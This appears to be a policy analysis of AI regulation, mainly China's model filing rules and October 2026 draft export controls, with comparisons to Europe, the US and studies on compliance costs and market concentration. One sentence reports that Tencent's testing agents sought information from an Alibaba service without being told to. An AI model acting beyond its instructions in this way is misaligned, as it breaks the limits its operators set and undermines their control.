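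Small firms seem to build on approved models more often than they train their own. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations grew by 120% and full filings by 66%. Many of the full filings are also for altered models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* reports that 92 of the capital's filed models were developed independently and 109 were fine-tuned from models already on the register. If the proportion were the same nationally, about 570 of the 2,200 filed or registered products would run on a model their own company developed. The true number could well be lower, since Beijing has an unusually high concentration of AI laboratories.

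A Chinese start-up that downloads a Qwen model and runs it on its own servers faces the full filing, but if it pays Alibaba to run the same model, it only has to register. This gives small firms a reason to remain customers of large ones, which weakens one of the advantages of open weights. The rules haven't stopped small firms from launching products, though, and we don't know how many would have chosen the paid service anyway because it was cheaper or easier.

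### Enforcement and misuse

The regulator can take down a public service that hasn't filed. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says removal is more likely if the service has many users or produces illegal content. It also says app stores must check for compliance before listing a service. A tiny service could probably go unnoticed for a while.

A national campaign in 2025 included a search for unfiled models. By June, platforms supervised by Shanghai's regulator had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal material, acted against about 1,400 accounts and taken down over 2,700 AI agents, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year's Chinese AI regulation. These figures show that officials were active and that some people lost access to unapproved products, but not that misuse fell. Removals rise when officials search harder, even if the amount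 of illegal material stays the same.

The hacking campaigns of autumn 2026 suggest that filing does little against people who run models privately. DeepSeek was on the register, yet Vapor Panda and the attackers of South Korean banks mainly used its models. The system wasn't designed to stop hacking abroad, so this isn't quite a failure, but it shows that a country can strictly enforce a large register of AI services while its models become popular with hackers.

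### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules aimed more directly at dangerous abilities, which would add 23 AI technologies to a list of controlled exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. The banned technologies would include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence.

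The draft would also require a licence to export the weights or other core technology of leading models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this requirement would cover any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the compute threshold, and the largest training runs had used only about a fifth as much. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion weights. The top-ten condition is vague enough to cover a small firm's specialised model if it did very well on one test or was widely used.

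China's draft AI export controls are fairly lenient towards open weights, though people have called them an export ban. Models already published would be exempt, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, which would let exports go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models over the internet. The exemption for published models gives developers a reason to release large models before the final rules take effect, which would work against any aim of keeping dangerous models scarce.

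The only part of the proposal that took effect at once was a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use abroad, according to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and forthcoming models. Nobody knows how a small developer without a legal department would fare under the new procedure.

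### What developers did next

Eight days after the draft came out, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the model's training. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The precautions doubled its failure rate. The model still did better than its predecessor, so a hacker who downloaded it would get a more useful tool than before. Nobody outside the company had checked the results, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

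On 4 November Tencent released Hy4, which it had trained to find and repair flaws but not to break into systems. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model posed a higher hacking risk. Tencent said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

Alibaba went further on 16 November by keeping the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, private. Customers can use the model only through Alibaba's paid service, though the company promised to publish smaller versions. The model has 2.4 trillion weights, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), and so exceeds the draft's size threshold.

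The draft probably doesn't explain all this, because the timing of K3.1 Pro suggests an earlier decision. Moonshot says it removed material from the training data, and it can't have done that, trained a model of about 3 trillion weights and tested it in eight days. DeepSeek took almost two months to pretrain a much smaller model. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai had also reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

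The government could still have influenced an early decision. Officials had been working on the draft since the first half of the year and had consulted companies, so developers may have acted on what they heard in private. Developers also had other reasons to be careful. American companies were restricting their own models' hacking abilities, and in October Tencent had to explain why agents it used for testing had sought information from an Alibaba service without being told to.

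Alibaba's decision is even harder to attribute to the draft. The company had already kept an earlier flagship closed in September 2025 (The Decoder, *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*). In July 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which is the same size as Qwen4-Max (The Decoder, *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*), so it seems to decide model by model. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, and the draft would have offered it an automatic licence to publish.

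A month of announcements from three companies is too little evidence to establish the draft's effect. The best test would be to compare what Chinese developers release above and below its thresholds once the final rules apply. If they kept publishing small models but stopped publishing large ones, while developers elsewhere published both, the rules would be a likely cause.

### Models withheld from Europe

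Several companies have withheld AI products from Europeans. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next models that could process images in the European Union, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It was particularly worried that data protection law might prevent it from training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, gave no rights over the image models to people living in the EU or companies based there, though they could still use another company's product that contained one. Text-only models remained available.

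Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones from 2024 until spring 2025, citing EU competition rules that apply to large technology platforms. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video-generation model, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea but contains no explanation. Neither company blamed the safety-testing duties in the EU's AI Act, so these cases are better evidence about European technology law in general than about testing laws.

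The licences mostly affect small developers who obey the law, since criminals can ignore them. These developers do lose access to some models, although nobody has measured how much this has harmed them, and they can often use other open-weight models instead.

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared how the coding output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users changed in Italy and in other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

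This design is much better than comparing company announcements, because the other countries show what would probably have happened without the ban. The study supports the idea that people who want a blocked model soon find a way to use it. But it covers ordinary programmers, and few criminals would have missed ChatGPT in early 2023.

The United States imposed a more sweeping restriction on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the country. Khawam reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Harmful and lawful users alike lost access immediately, which was possible only because the models were closed.

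### Estimates of compliance costs

The most widely quoted cost estimates for Europe's AI Act cover its rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, not its rules on general-purpose models. A 2021 study paid for by the European Commission and led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a small company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, plus about €71,000 a year maintaining it. Many firms that sell medical devices or machinery already have such a system.

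The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the Commission's material to make a much more alarming prediction in 2021: that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. The researchers who did the Commission's study objected that this applied the costs for high-risk systems far too widely. They were right, since the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. But the Commission had an interest too, because it was proposing the law.

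Both estimates are predictions made three years before the Act became law and before ChatGPT existed. Even the Commission's figure is substantial for a small firm with a high-risk product. At €330,000, the quality system would cost more than the chip time DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. A small developer of a general-purpose model should pay far less to meet its basic duties, but there is no good public estimate of the amount.

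### Whether regulation entrenches large firms

Opponents of AI regulation often say that it helps large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers over many customers. The best evidence for this comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began enforcing on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after that date. These suppliers provide services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many collect personal data.

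One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The same percentage rise would take the invented four-firm AI market described earlier from 3,000 to about 3,500. Google's and Facebook's suppliers gained relative share. Most of the increase in concentration was among suppliers that used personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it.

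The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely. The study measured how many websites used each supplier, not the suppliers' revenue or profit. Because the GDPR also applied to foreign websites with European visitors, the researchers had no large comparison group of similar websites that the law didn't cover.

Part of this probably applies to AI. A website owner who feared a fine could drop an unfamiliar supplier and keep Google. A bank choosing a model may prefer a supplier with a large legal department, even if the law puts no duties on smaller suppliers. But the GDPR applied to small suppliers too, whereas the revenue and compute thresholds in the American state laws and Europe's safety-testing rules exempt small actors. If those laws have any direct effect on concentration, they should reduce it by burdening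 the leaders.

China is a better test because its filing rules have no exemption for small firms that offer chatbots to the public. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of registration data by the research firm Trivium China, found 971 tools presented as large models and described competition among basic language models as "extremely diffuse". Alibaba had 66 registrations and DeepSeek had three, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of a company's importance. But with so many competitors, it is hard to believe that the filing rules have closed the market. They may still have made it more concentrated, which is hard to check because there is no Chinese market without the rules to compare it with.

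The worry about entrenchment is therefore strongest for duties that apply regardless of a firm's size, or that make customers nervous about small suppliers. It is a weak objection to the thresholds now in American law. A licensing system would deserve more suspicion, because established firms could lobby over who gets a licence and a new competitor might have to wait months for permission to release a model.

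### Whether regulators can do the job

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would be feasible in the United States. They write that a rule can go wrong by not matching the harm it is supposed to prevent, or by serving one goal at the expense of another. China's filing system is an example of the first problem if its purpose is to prevent hacking, since it tests what a chatbot says.

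Disclosure is easier to require than registration, licensing or audits, but it helps only if somebody can check what a company discloses and act on it. Registration requires officials to decide what counts as a separate model. Counting every fine-tuned copy would fill the register with thousands of nearly identical entries, while counting none would miss the altered models that people worry about. Licensing requires a standard for deciding who passes, but there is no agreed test of whether a model is safe. Safety and competition also conflict most clearly in licensing, because a strict licence may improve safety while keeping competitors out. Auditors also need standards, access to the company, and independence from the client that pays them.

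Guha and colleagues see more promise in measures that help a government learn about risks, such as reports of harmful incidents and official supervision of outside auditors. Registration also seems most useful for finding the responsible developer quickly after something goes wrong, and much less useful as a barrier.

Their doubts about feasibility are partly out of date. China has filed more than 1,200 services, so a government can run such a system on a large scale. But China's regulator already supervised online speech and had pass marks to apply, though it had to invent them. An agency certifying that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon would face a harder scientific problem, and courts could overrule it.

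### What would show that a registry reduced misuse

To find out whether a registry reduces misuse, researchers would need to count a harm, such as network break-ins or frauds that used AI, in the same way before and after the law. They would also need a comparison, such as a similar country without a registry, or models that had to register at different times. The study of Connecticut's handgun permits had both, because American states record homicides and some had no permit law.

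For AI, each incident record would have to show which model was used, whether its developer had registered it, and whether the attacker had altered it. Otherwise a fall in misuse of registered models could mean that criminals had switched to unregistered ones. Investigators can often identify a model only when the attacker is careless, like the one who left session records from the South Korean bank thefts in open folders. More reporting after a law takes effect could also make misuse appear to rise when it had fallen.

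No government appears to have published data of this kind. China releases totals of approved services and removed material, and the incident reports that California and New York require will mostly cover catastrophic risks, which should be too rare to reveal a trend. Security companies might come closest to a usable measure if they published, each month, how often they found each model in attacks and how many attacks they investigated. CrowdStrike and its competitors already collect some of this information, but they release it one campaign at a time.
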